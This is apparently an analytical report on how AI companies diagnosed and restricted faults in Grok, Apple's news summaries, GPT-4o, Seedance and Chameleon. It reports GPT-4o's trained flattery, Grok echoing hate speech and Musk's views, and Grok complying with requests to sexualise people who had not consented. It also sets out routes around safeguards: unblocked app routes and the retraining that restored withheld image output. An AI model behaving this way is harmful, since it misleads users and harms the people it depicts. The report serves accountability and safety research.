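To find the responsible wording, xAI ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It identified three instructions: to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to echo any hate speech already in the thread.

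This is the right kind of experiment, because if removing a line stops the posts while the weights stay the same, the posts depended on that line. But xAI reported only its conclusion, not how many prompts the team had tried or how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. xAI did publish the new system prompt, so outsiders could at least read the instructions that replaced the old ones.

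Even if the three lines were necessary, they were hardly enough to produce Grok's posts. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread might only make another model rude, so the rest must have come from Grok's training or from the posts it was reading. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, pointed out to Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant. Mahadevan also said that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. Both points can be true. The update was independent of the language model, but that doesn't mean the posts were. Engadget reports that some Nazi references appeared without any prompting from users, and xAI's explanation that Grok was echoing other posts fits those cases less well.

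Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, a line that is not among the three it later blamed. On 9 July, as already planned, the company replaced Grok 3 with a new model, Grok 4. So an outsider who saw only that the posts had stopped could not tell which change had stopped them.

The New York Times did run a controlled comparison, though on a different fault. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on various dates. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it named the left. A version sold to businesses without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT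 or Gemini.

This is good evidence that the instructions produced much of Grok's political slant. It does not show what produced the praise of Hitler, which the 41 questions were not designed to test. The instructions also gave xAI only limited control over the slant. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, according to the Times analysis quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so xAI presumably did not want the leftward shifts.

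Within days xAI was repairing two more faults, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded (Willison (2025), *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI attributed the second fault to the model reasoning from the fact that xAI had made it. The company still dealt with both faults by adding lines to the prompts, so a repair to the instructions is poor evidence that the instructions caused the fault.

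### Apple's news summaries

Packaging can also do harm through the way a product displays the model's output. Apple's iPhone software had a feature that condensed several notifications into a line or two. In December 2024 it showed some readers the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The claim appeared as an alert from the BBC's own app, next to the BBC's logo. The feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025).

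A model wrote the false sentence. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a small Apple model running on the phone. The packaging added a second harm by attributing the sentence to the BBC. If Apple had shown the same summary in its own panel, readers would still have been misinformed, but they would have known that the summary came from Apple.

The BBC complained in December. In January 2025 Apple promised an update to make the role of AI clearer, but critics said this did not go far enough. Apple then announced that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable". It said it was working on improvements but did not explain what had gone wrong. Unlike xAI, it did not claim that its model was sound. Summaries continued for all other apps, now in italics. Apple's release notes for iOS 18.3, reproduced by MacTrast, describe the same arrangement.

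This nearly contained the hazard of false headlines under a publisher's name on phones with the new software. Phones without the update presumably went on summarising the news. Apple had only reduced exposure to false summaries in general, since there is no reason to think the model became more accurate at summarising a group chat. Stopping there may have been sensible, because a garbled message from a friend misleads one person, who can open the original, whereas a garbled headline can mislead many people on the authority of a news organisation.

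Apple brought the news summaries back with iOS 26, later in 2025, and most of the visible changes were to the packaging. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reported that in a test version that July, only the option for news apps carried a warning, in red, that summarising might change the meaning of headlines. News summaries also got their own visual style, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Apple seems to have improved the summarising models as well, though 9to5Mac found that it said little about what had changed.

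A label helps the publisher more than the reader, because it shows that the BBC did not write the sentence, which may still be false. Apple warned on the setup screen that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes", according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had asked Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Changing the packaging could not meet that standard, and probably no available model could either.

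### An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI had a fault that it could not properly repair from outside the model. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training favours those with the best combined score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

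Some invented numbers show how a modest change in the mix can reverse the outcome. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has weight *w* and the ratings have weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by

*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 2

When *w* is 0.8, the honest answer leads by 0.4, so training favours honesty. When *w* is 0.6, the honest answer trails by 0.2, so training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still has the larger weight.

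OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a rollback that took about 24 hours. The restored model could still flatter users who asked it to, but it was less likely to do so unasked. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, the rollback changed the model's propensity to flatter, not its capability.

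OpenAI confirmed that a phrase in GPT-4o's system prompt did not cause the model's flattery, though the prompt had been the main suspect for a day or two. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison then obtained the old and new prompts (Willison (2025), *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*) and found that the old one included an instruction to "match the user’s vibe", which seemed to explain the flattery. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began, and OpenAI confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

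### Changing one thing at a time

The basic way to locate a fault is to keep the same weights, change the packaging and see whether the fault remains. If it persists under quite different instructions, it is probably in the model. If it disappears, the packaging at least contributed.

The replacement packaging has to be neutral for this to work. OpenAI's emergency prompt told GPT-4o to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Someone comparing answers before and after that change might well have seen less flattery and blamed the old prompt, when the new one was only suppressing a fault in the weights. It would be better to remove the suspect instruction without replacing it, or to go back to packaging used before the trouble began. Replies also vary between runs, so a few good answers prove little.

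Conversely, a tester can keep the packaging and change the weights. Something like this happened with GPT-4o. The line about the user's vibe had apparently been in the prompt with earlier weights without causing an outcry, and the flattery began with the new weights.

Both comparisons might come out positive for Grok's posts, because the fault may have needed both a bad instruction and a model disposed to respond to it in a particular way. If so, removing either would stop the posts. Removing the instruction was a reasonable fix for the bot on X, and much quicker than retraining. But customers who use Grok through the API write their own instructions, and one of them might innocently ask for a blunt, engaging assistant that matches the tone of its users. Whether that customer would have a problem depends on the model's weights, which xAI did not change when it fixed the bot.

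Companies have good reasons to prefer blaming the packaging. Doing so implies a quick and cheap repair, and it reassures everyone who uses the same model in another product. xAI issued its statement a few days after releasing Grok 4, and it had given similar explanations before. In February 2025 one of its engineers blamed an employee's change to the prompt when Grok ignored sources critical of Musk, and in May the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of both houses of Congress objected to this pattern. They asked what xAI did to limit antisemitic material in its training data, and whether its tests had shown any warning signs before the updates.

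xAI's account could still be true, and the Times experiment showed how strongly Grok responds to its instructions. But OpenAI's account of GPT-4o deserves more trust on its face, because OpenAI blamed its own training and admitted overruling its testers. A company that blames the packaging could support its case by publishing the old instructions, their dates, and the rate of bad outputs with and without them. It could also let outsiders run the model without the packaging, as the Times did with Grok. Google published no such comparison for Gemini, so prompt rewriting remains the most likely explanation of its pictures but is unconfirmed.

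## What does switching off an image or voice feature do to the model?

When Google paused Gemini's images of people in 2024, the chatbot itself lost no ability, because it only wrote descriptions that a separate model, Imagen 2, turned into images. In some newer products, a single model produces the text as well as the images or speech, so it may still be able to produce them after the company switches the feature off.

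### Three ways to build image and voice output

The simplest design uses a second model as a tool. ChatGPT's Voice Mode worked this way when OpenAI launched it in September 2023. A language model wrote each reply, and Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model, read it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine starts with random noise and gradually cleans it up until it sounds like a particular speaker reading the text. To switch speech off, OpenAI would only have had to stop sending text to Voice Engine. Voice Engine would have kept its ability to generate speech, which the language model never had. Developers could also use Voice Engine through an API from November 2023, and switching speech off in the ChatGPT app would not have affected them.

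Another design connects a language model to an encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can process, and a decoder, which turns the language model's output into a picture. The decoder is a diffusion model, like Voice Engine. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes several research models of this type, including DreamLLM and Emu2. Switching the feature off means disconnecting the decoder. The language model can still compute the decoder's input, but it can't produce a picture on its own. Anyone who has both the language model and the decoder can reconnect them. Someone who has only the language model would need to train a new decoder, which is more work but possible.

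In the third design, a single model generates the picture or sound itself. Meta's Chameleon is an example. An image tokeniser converts sections of a picture into entries from a fixed list, called a codebook, so the picture becomes a string of tokens. To draw, the model predicts one image token after another, just as it predicts words, and a small decoder converts the finished string into pixels. GPT-4o also belongs in this group. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that the same neural network processes all its inputs and outputs.

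A company can switch off image output in such a model by ruling out image tokens whenever the software picks the next token, or by never passing those tokens to the decoder. Neither method changes the weights. In the third phase of GPT-4o's outside testing, 65 testers used a version that produced text, audio and images. The version in the next phase, which testers used through the iPhone app, produced audio. A tester in the app could not tell whether the later version had lost the ability to produce images or OpenAI was just not using it.

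| Design | Example | What "off" usually means | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model as a tool | Voice Engine in ChatGPT's first Voice Mode | The software stops calling the second model | The second model keeps the ability, which the language model never had |
| A component added to a language model | DreamLLM, Emu2 | The company disconnects the decoder | The language model can still prepare a picture but not draw it |
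| One model for everything | Chameleon, GPT-4o | The software rules out some tokens or blocks the finished output | The weights keep the ability unless the company retrains them |

### How GPT-4o gets its voice

GPT-4o takes its voice from a recorded sample in its system prompt. During the later stages of training, OpenAI gave the model ideal answers spoken in the sample's voice. The sample is an input, like the written instructions, so changing it should change the voice without changing the weights. However, OpenAI trained the model on a small set of chosen voices, so it may copy others less well.

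During testing, OpenAI found that the model also, on rare occasions, began to speak like the person talking to it, even though nobody had chosen that voice. In one recording OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. A plausible explanation is that the conversation contained two voices, the sample's and the tester's, and the model continued with the wrong one when predicting what came next.

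These accidents show that the model was not limited to OpenAI's chosen voices. The model was presumably never trained on these testers' voices, so it must have picked them up from the conversation. Willison (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, concluded that the underlying model can evidently produce almost any voice and that OpenAI had locked this down. A few accidents may not be enough evidence for "almost any" voice.

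OpenAI restricted the model's voice in two ways. It trained the model to answer in preset voices created with voice actors. This training changed the weights, but mainly by making the model less likely to use other voices, and OpenAI still describes unintentional imitation as a weakness of the model. OpenAI also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model speaks and stops it if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

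OpenAI reports the classifier's performance over a conversation with two measures:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the important figure for preventing imitation, and a recall of 1.0 means the classifier caught every deviation in the test. The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI limits the claim to "meaningful" deviations and doesn't mention any attempts to fool the classifier when describing the samples. Even if a classifier misses none of *n* samples, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so one with a perfect score on 300 samples could still miss about one deviation in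 a hundred.

A precision of 0.96 means that 4% of the alarms were false, but the proportion could be far higher in ordinary use. If half the test conversations contained a deviation, the classifier would have raised a false alarm in about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in a thousand contains a deviation, the classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. The actual numbers depend on the make-up of the test, but OpenAI acknowledges that it disconnects some conversations unnecessarily, particularly when people are not speaking English. This is a drawback of leaving the ability in the weights and relying on a filter to catch it.

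OpenAI was also worried that GPT-4o would reproduce copyrighted music. It built filters to block any output containing music and, for the first limited release of the new voice mode, instructed the model not to sing at all. Neither measure suggests that GPT-4o had lost the ability to sing.

### The withdrawal of Sky

ChatGPT's original Voice Mode offered five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson's team raised concerns about Sky, which many people thought sounded like her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to be one of ChatGPT's voices in September 2023, but she declined. He asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before OpenAI presented GPT-4o. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May. In OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), Altman says that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, cast before OpenAI first approached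 Johansson, and that OpenAI never intended a resemblance.

OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4o's own voice mode, so the Sky that users lost came from Voice Engine. That model needs only 15 seconds of a person's speech and the matching text, and OpenAI says that it does not fine-tune the model for individual speakers. If *t* is the text, *s* is the voice sample and *V* is Voice Engine, the speech that a user hears is

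*V*(*t*, *s*)

When OpenAI withdrew Sky, it removed one voice option from ChatGPT. The underlying model, Voice Engine, had to stay the same because the other four voices relied on it. It could presumably still produce a voice like Sky's from the old recording or from 15 seconds of speech by anyone with a similar voice.

Removing the preset was still an effective remedy for the complaint, because ChatGPT users could not supply their own voice samples and OpenAI alone decided which voices the product used. If the risk was that OpenAI would offer the public a voice that people took for Johansson's, dropping Sky from all its products contained that risk.

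The suspension did very little to reduce the broader risk that someone might imitate Johansson with AI. OpenAI was already letting a small group of partners create custom voices with Voice Engine, under contracts that prohibited impersonation and required the original speaker's consent. People could later run other speech models, such as Microsoft's VibeVoice, on their own computers. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published two months before the dispute, had recommended a "no-go voice list" for any broad release. The list would block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people, whereas withdrawing Sky removed only one voice.

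OpenAI says the voice actors did further work for GPT-4o's new voice capabilities. If Sky's actress was among them, GPT-4o may also have learned from her recordings, and pausing the Sky preset would not have undone that.

### Seedance 2.0 and the voice from a photograph

OpenAI could withdraw its Sky voice by removing a recording. ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, faced a harder problem in February 2026, when its video model produced a man's voice without any recording of him.

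ByteDance opened its Seedance 2.0 model for public testing in its Jimeng app on Saturday 7 February. Two days later Pan Tianhong, who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about it. Pan told CGTN (2026) that he had uploaded only his face, with no text or recording. The technology news site TechNode reported that the model gave him a voice almost identical to his own. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that it also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

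Seedance 2.0 generates picture and sound together. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), ByteDance's report on the previous version, describes a diffusion model with two branches and a module that joins them, which helps to match speech to lip movements. TechNode reports that the newer model also has two branches. A model like this has to generate some voice for a talking face, and if the user supplies only a photograph, it has to base the voice on that. For most people, it might generate a voice of about the right age and sex. But Pan has published many videos, and the model may have learned to associate his face with his voice from those videos in training. The office also suggests this, since you can't tell where someone works from their face, though the photograph may have shown some of the background.

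This is an inference from one demonstration, in which Pan judged his own voice. A proper test would use photographs of both well-known and obscure people and ask listeners who did not know the answers to match the voices. If the model succeeded only with well-known people, it would probably have memorised them. It would be more alarming if the model also succeeded with obscure people, because then anyone's photograph would be enough to reproduce their voice.

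On the day of Pan's post, the operators of ByteDance's Jimeng announced "urgent changes" and said they would no longer accept realistic photos or videos of people as reference material. Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, also began requiring anyone creating a digital double to record their own face and voice first. ByteDance gave no reason for the ban on photos, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026).

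These measures restrict what users can put into the model. The published evidence is thin, but it suggests that ByteDance did not change the model itself. In April, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the model, gave the identifier of the version then on offer as "doubao-seedance-2-0-260128". If the last six digits are a date, customers were still using a version from 28 January, before Pan's test. This is only a hint, because a company can replace a model's weights without changing its name. In the same report, ByteDance praises how well the model reproduces a subject's appearance and voice from reference material, so it was evidently not trying to remove that ability in general.

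Removing only the link between Pan's face and his voice would be difficult, because the model must link faces to voices in general to make any convincing talking figure. ByteDance could have prevented the harm without retraining by muting every clip based on an uploaded face, but users would have lost all dialogue in those clips. It blocked the photographs instead, which prevented Pan's experiment and left the sound on for everything else.

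People who cannot upload a photo can still type a famous name. Fortune (2026) reported that on 13 February the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained that Seedance 2.0 was using its members' voices and likenesses without permission. One widely shared clip showed AI versions of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting. Its maker may have uploaded pictures before the ban or used none at all. Two days after the union's complaint, an executive at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, announced that Seedance 2.0 would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and copyrighted characters. This comes from a timeline that Caixin Global (2026) labels as AI-generated, so the exact wording may be unreliable. A ban on generating faces would go much further than a ban on uploading them because it would also cover typed requests.

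Seedance 2.0 users could later make videos of real people again. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a help page for ComfyUI, a popular program for making AI images and video, describes the process. The user uploads a portrait, and ByteDance sends a link to a "liveness check", which takes less than a minute on a phone and is meant to prove that the person in the portrait is present. Once the person passes, the model can generate video of them with matching speech. For later photos of the same person, ByteDance only compares the face with the verified one.

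ByteDance kept this arrangement for Seedance 2.5, which it released on 31 July 2026. The model builds on the same architecture and accepts up to 30 images and 10 audio clips at once, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, says in its documentation that both versions refuse realistic faces until the person shown has passed the check. It also warns that the system may mistake an AI-generated face for a real one, so the block probably relies on a face detector that makes errors. ByteDance added further safeguards in August after a copyright dispute with Hollywood's studios, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

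The liveness check protects against misuse better than the original ban did. It lets Pan make a video of himself in his own voice but stops a stranger who has Pan's photograph from doing so, unless the stranger defeats the check or finds a way to reach the model without it. It also means that ByteDance relies entirely on access control. No public test shows whether the current models would still produce Pan's voice from his face alone, so for now it is safest to assume that they would.

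### Restoring the pictures that Meta withheld

Meta released Chameleon's weights in 2024, so outsiders could examine them, unlike the weights of GPT-4o, Voice Engine or Seedance. Meta had trained Chameleon on text and images together, and the Chameleon paper showed that the model could interpret and generate images. The released version accepted images but did not produce any.

Chern and colleagues, a team at the Generative AI Research Lab, restored the missing function and named the result Anole. They retrained only a small part of the output layer, the last step in the network. By that point, the rest of the network has condensed everything in the conversation so far into a list of numbers, *h*. The output layer has a row of weights *w* for every token, whether a piece of a word or a piece of a picture, and gives token *i* the score

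score of token *i* = *w*ᵢ · *h*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next. Chern and colleagues trained the rows for image tokens and froze nearly everything else.

This is why so few weights are involved. If the codebook has *K* entries and *h* contains *d* numbers, the image rows hold *K* × *d* weights. With 8,192 entries and 4,096 numbers, both typical for this kind of model, that comes to 33.6 million. Chern and colleagues put their total at under 40 million, or less than 0.6% of a model with seven billion weights.

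They trained these rows on 5,859 pictures from a public collection of art images. Training took about 30 minutes on eight A100s, a common data-centre processor at the time. A hobbyist could easily afford to rent those four processor-hours.

So little training was enough because Chameleon had already learned about images during Meta's training. The image rows only convert what is already in *h* into scores. One of Anole's published pictures shows dinosaurs walking through Times Square among tourists taking photos. For the rows to pick suitable tokens for this scene, the frozen part of the network must already have computed roughly what belonged in each place. It could not have learned to do that from the few thousand art images, because its weights did not change.

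The plumbing firm's tester in the first section faced the same question of whether extra training had brought out an ability or supplied it. For Anole, the evidence strongly suggests that the training brought out an ability the model already had. Chern and colleagues could have strengthened the case with a control, such as giving the same brief training to a similar model that had never learned from pictures. If that model produced only noise, the ability would clearly have come from Meta's original training.

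The quality of the restored function is much less certain. Chern and colleagues show about fifteen pictures made from written descriptions, along with some illustrated answers, including a recipe for cooking eggs. They describe the pictures as high in quality and close to the instructions. But they chose the examples themselves, reported no score or failure rate, and did not compare Anole with the version of Chameleon that Meta had kept back. They also list following instructions precisely as something to improve. Anole recovered the ability to make pictures, but it may have made them much less well than Meta's own version could.

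Chern and colleagues warn that they had not trained Anole's restored image generation to be safe. If Meta had released image output itself, it could have first trained the model to refuse certain requests. Because Meta withheld the feature, the first people to use it in the downloaded model got a version without that training.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same to GPT-4o, because the method requires access to the output layer and OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers. A block on image or voice output can therefore last in a closed model, though it could not in Chameleon. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but the company decides what kinds of data to accept and can exclude images and audio.

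Anole suggests that if a company trains a closed model to produce text, pictures and speech, and then blocks the pictures, the ability to draw probably survives in the weights. The company, or anyone who stole the weights, could restore that ability with little or no training. Anole is weaker evidence about a model retrained specifically to draw worse, because Chern and colleagues worked with a network whose knowledge of images was still largely intact.

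## What did restricting Grok's image editing in January 2026 achieve?

Outsiders learned much more about Grok's image editing than about Seedance. In January 2026, xAI and its social network, X, restricted Grok's image editing in several steps while journalists and researchers kept testing what was still available.

People on X could get Grok to alter a photograph in two main ways. They could tag Grok in a reply to a post and describe the change, and Grok's account would publish the altered picture in the same thread. They could also use an edit button, which X added shortly before Christmas 2025. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the button worked on any image on X and that users could not opt out their pictures. Grok was also available in a tab inside X, in a separate app and on its own website. There, the image and video generator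 Grok Imagine had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025.

During December, more and more users asked Grok to undress people, mostly women, in photographs. On 31 December, Elon Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok typically refused to produce full nudity but would put the people in photographs into revealing clothes.

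### How many images were sexualised

The Times was one of several groups that estimated this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published its figures the same day, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* summarises them. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, produced the widely quoted figure of 6,700 images an hour, reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, has the earliest large sample. All four looked only at images Grok's account had posted publicly on X.

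| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model classified 20,000 images; Bouchaud checked 100 by hand | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
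| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January; reporters checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Analysis of the images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

These figures are closer than they look. Averaged over the period, the Times estimate is about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's is about 11,400. Oh's figure is lower, but it covers only one day. The three also counted slightly different things. The Times counted only images of women, while CCDH also included men and children. By Oh's count, the other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

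Sampling error has little effect on the main totals. With a sample of 20,000 images, it is less than one percentage point either way on CCDH's 65%. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definitions matter more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include a user's edit of their own holiday photo. None of the four measured consent, but Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. Although that sample included ordinary questions as well as image requests, it suggests that most of the people in the pictures had not asked for them. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined, so most of the other people were probably private individuals or minor influencers.

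### The restrictions of 9 and 14 January

On 9 January (the Times gives the 8th), Grok began telling people who tagged it that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. This affected only free users' public replies. TechSpot reported that image editing remained available on X's desktop site and by long-pressing a picture in X's app. The separate Grok app still made pictures for people without subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). *Grok’d*, an analysis by CIR, a group that investigates online abuse, noted that the Grok website required no login or bank card.

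Subscribers could still do everything that had caused the outcry. WIRED's *X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem* reported that Grok still made sexualised images for them that day, though far fewer appeared in a public feed of its images. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified accounts requested 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate and nobody subscribed to regain the feature, the number of images would have fallen by 78%, a large reduction in exposure.

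A leading women's group called the paywall on Grok's image editing the "monetization of abuse". CIR shared the objection but also saw some use in it. Paying users are easier to identify, and requiring billing details makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name, though this helps only if X bans people.

Late on 14 January, with several governments investigating Grok and two already blocking it, X announced two more measures. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for subscribers as well as free users. It also said that, in countries where such images are illegal, it would block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing through the Grok account or "in Grok in X".

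The Record found the combination of a worldwide block and a country block confusing, since the first would seem to make the second unnecessary. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* suggests that X may have blocked altered photographs everywhere but newly generated pictures only where they were illegal. The country block also covered more of X. Gizmodo understood one of the updates to apply to the Grok tabs as well as the public account, which fits the words "in Grok in X".

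The table gives the coverage that X announced, along with what reporters found where the announcement was unclear.

| Route | Subscribers only, 9 January | Block on revealing edits, 14 January | Block by country, 14 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies by Grok's account | Closed to free users | Covered for everyone | Covered |
| Edit button on X | Left open | Unclear; free users could still edit pictures the next day | Unclear |
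| Grok tab inside X | Left open | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Separate Grok app and website | Left open | Left open | Unclear |
| API | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Washington Times (2026) found on the afternoon of 15 January that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button, even though X had just said that only subscribers could create or edit images with Grok. The last column is uncertain for the app and website because a remark in WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* is ambiguous. An X spokesperson understood the country block to apply to "both its app and website", which could mean X's or Grok's.

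X did not say which countries it had blocked, so outsiders could not easily check whether the block worked. At best, it reduced access in those countries, while people elsewhere kept whatever access they had.

### What testers could still do

On 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics took another sample of images from Grok's account on X's public feed. Fewer than 10% showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half in late December. Most of those two days came before X's announcement. The paywall might explain some of the change if subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else, but X had probably started blocking some requests before the announcement.

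Combining this with the paywall gives a rough idea of the total effect. If the number of images fell to 22% of its earlier level, and the proportion showing minimal clothing fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images remaining was

0.22 × (0.10 / 0.53) ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of what it would have been. AI Forensics reported proportions, not daily totals, so this depends on the same assumption about subscribers as before. It does fit what Bouchaud told WIRED after the announcement, which was that X seemed to have "pulled the plug" and that Grok's account now rarely made bikini images of women.

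The block on X had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Around April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. Many showed pop stars or actresses in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. xAI may have been blocking particular kinds of clothing, so users could still request others. Still, dozens of images in a month is far fewer than thousands an hour, even if NBC found only a fraction of them.

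Grok was much more permissive outside X. Around 15 January, WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the Grok website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from pictures of two men. Grok's app in Britain asked for a year of birth and then made the image. Bouchaud could still generate photorealistic nudity on the website, "in ways that Grok on X cannot". But the website blocked some of Bouchaud's attempts, and members of a pornography forum disagreed about whether their usual methods still worked. xAI may have been tightening moderation on the website too, without announcing it.

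Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* provides the best evidence on how often Grok complied. Nine reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often after telling it that the person had not consented.

| Dates | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Success rate |
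|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases across both rounds. The other failures included error messages, pictures of different people and no response, so some may not have been refusals.

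The success rate fell by 14 percentage points between the two rounds, but with so few attempts, the drop could be due to chance. xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the rounds. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results do not show how Grok would have handled those requests.

When Reuters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time. A company could therefore offer public image generation and still refuse these requests. CIR thought a fairly simple filter would have helped, because more than half of the abusive requests it collected on 7 January used similar or repeated wording. People would try to get round such a filter, but xAI could have applied it to every route to Grok's image editing at once.

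Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The sample can't show how often Grok complied with such requests, because nobody knows how many it refused. Some of the content may also have been permitted, since Musk said Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. However, the material also included deepfakes of politicians and apparent minors, some of which AI Forensics reported to the French authorities.

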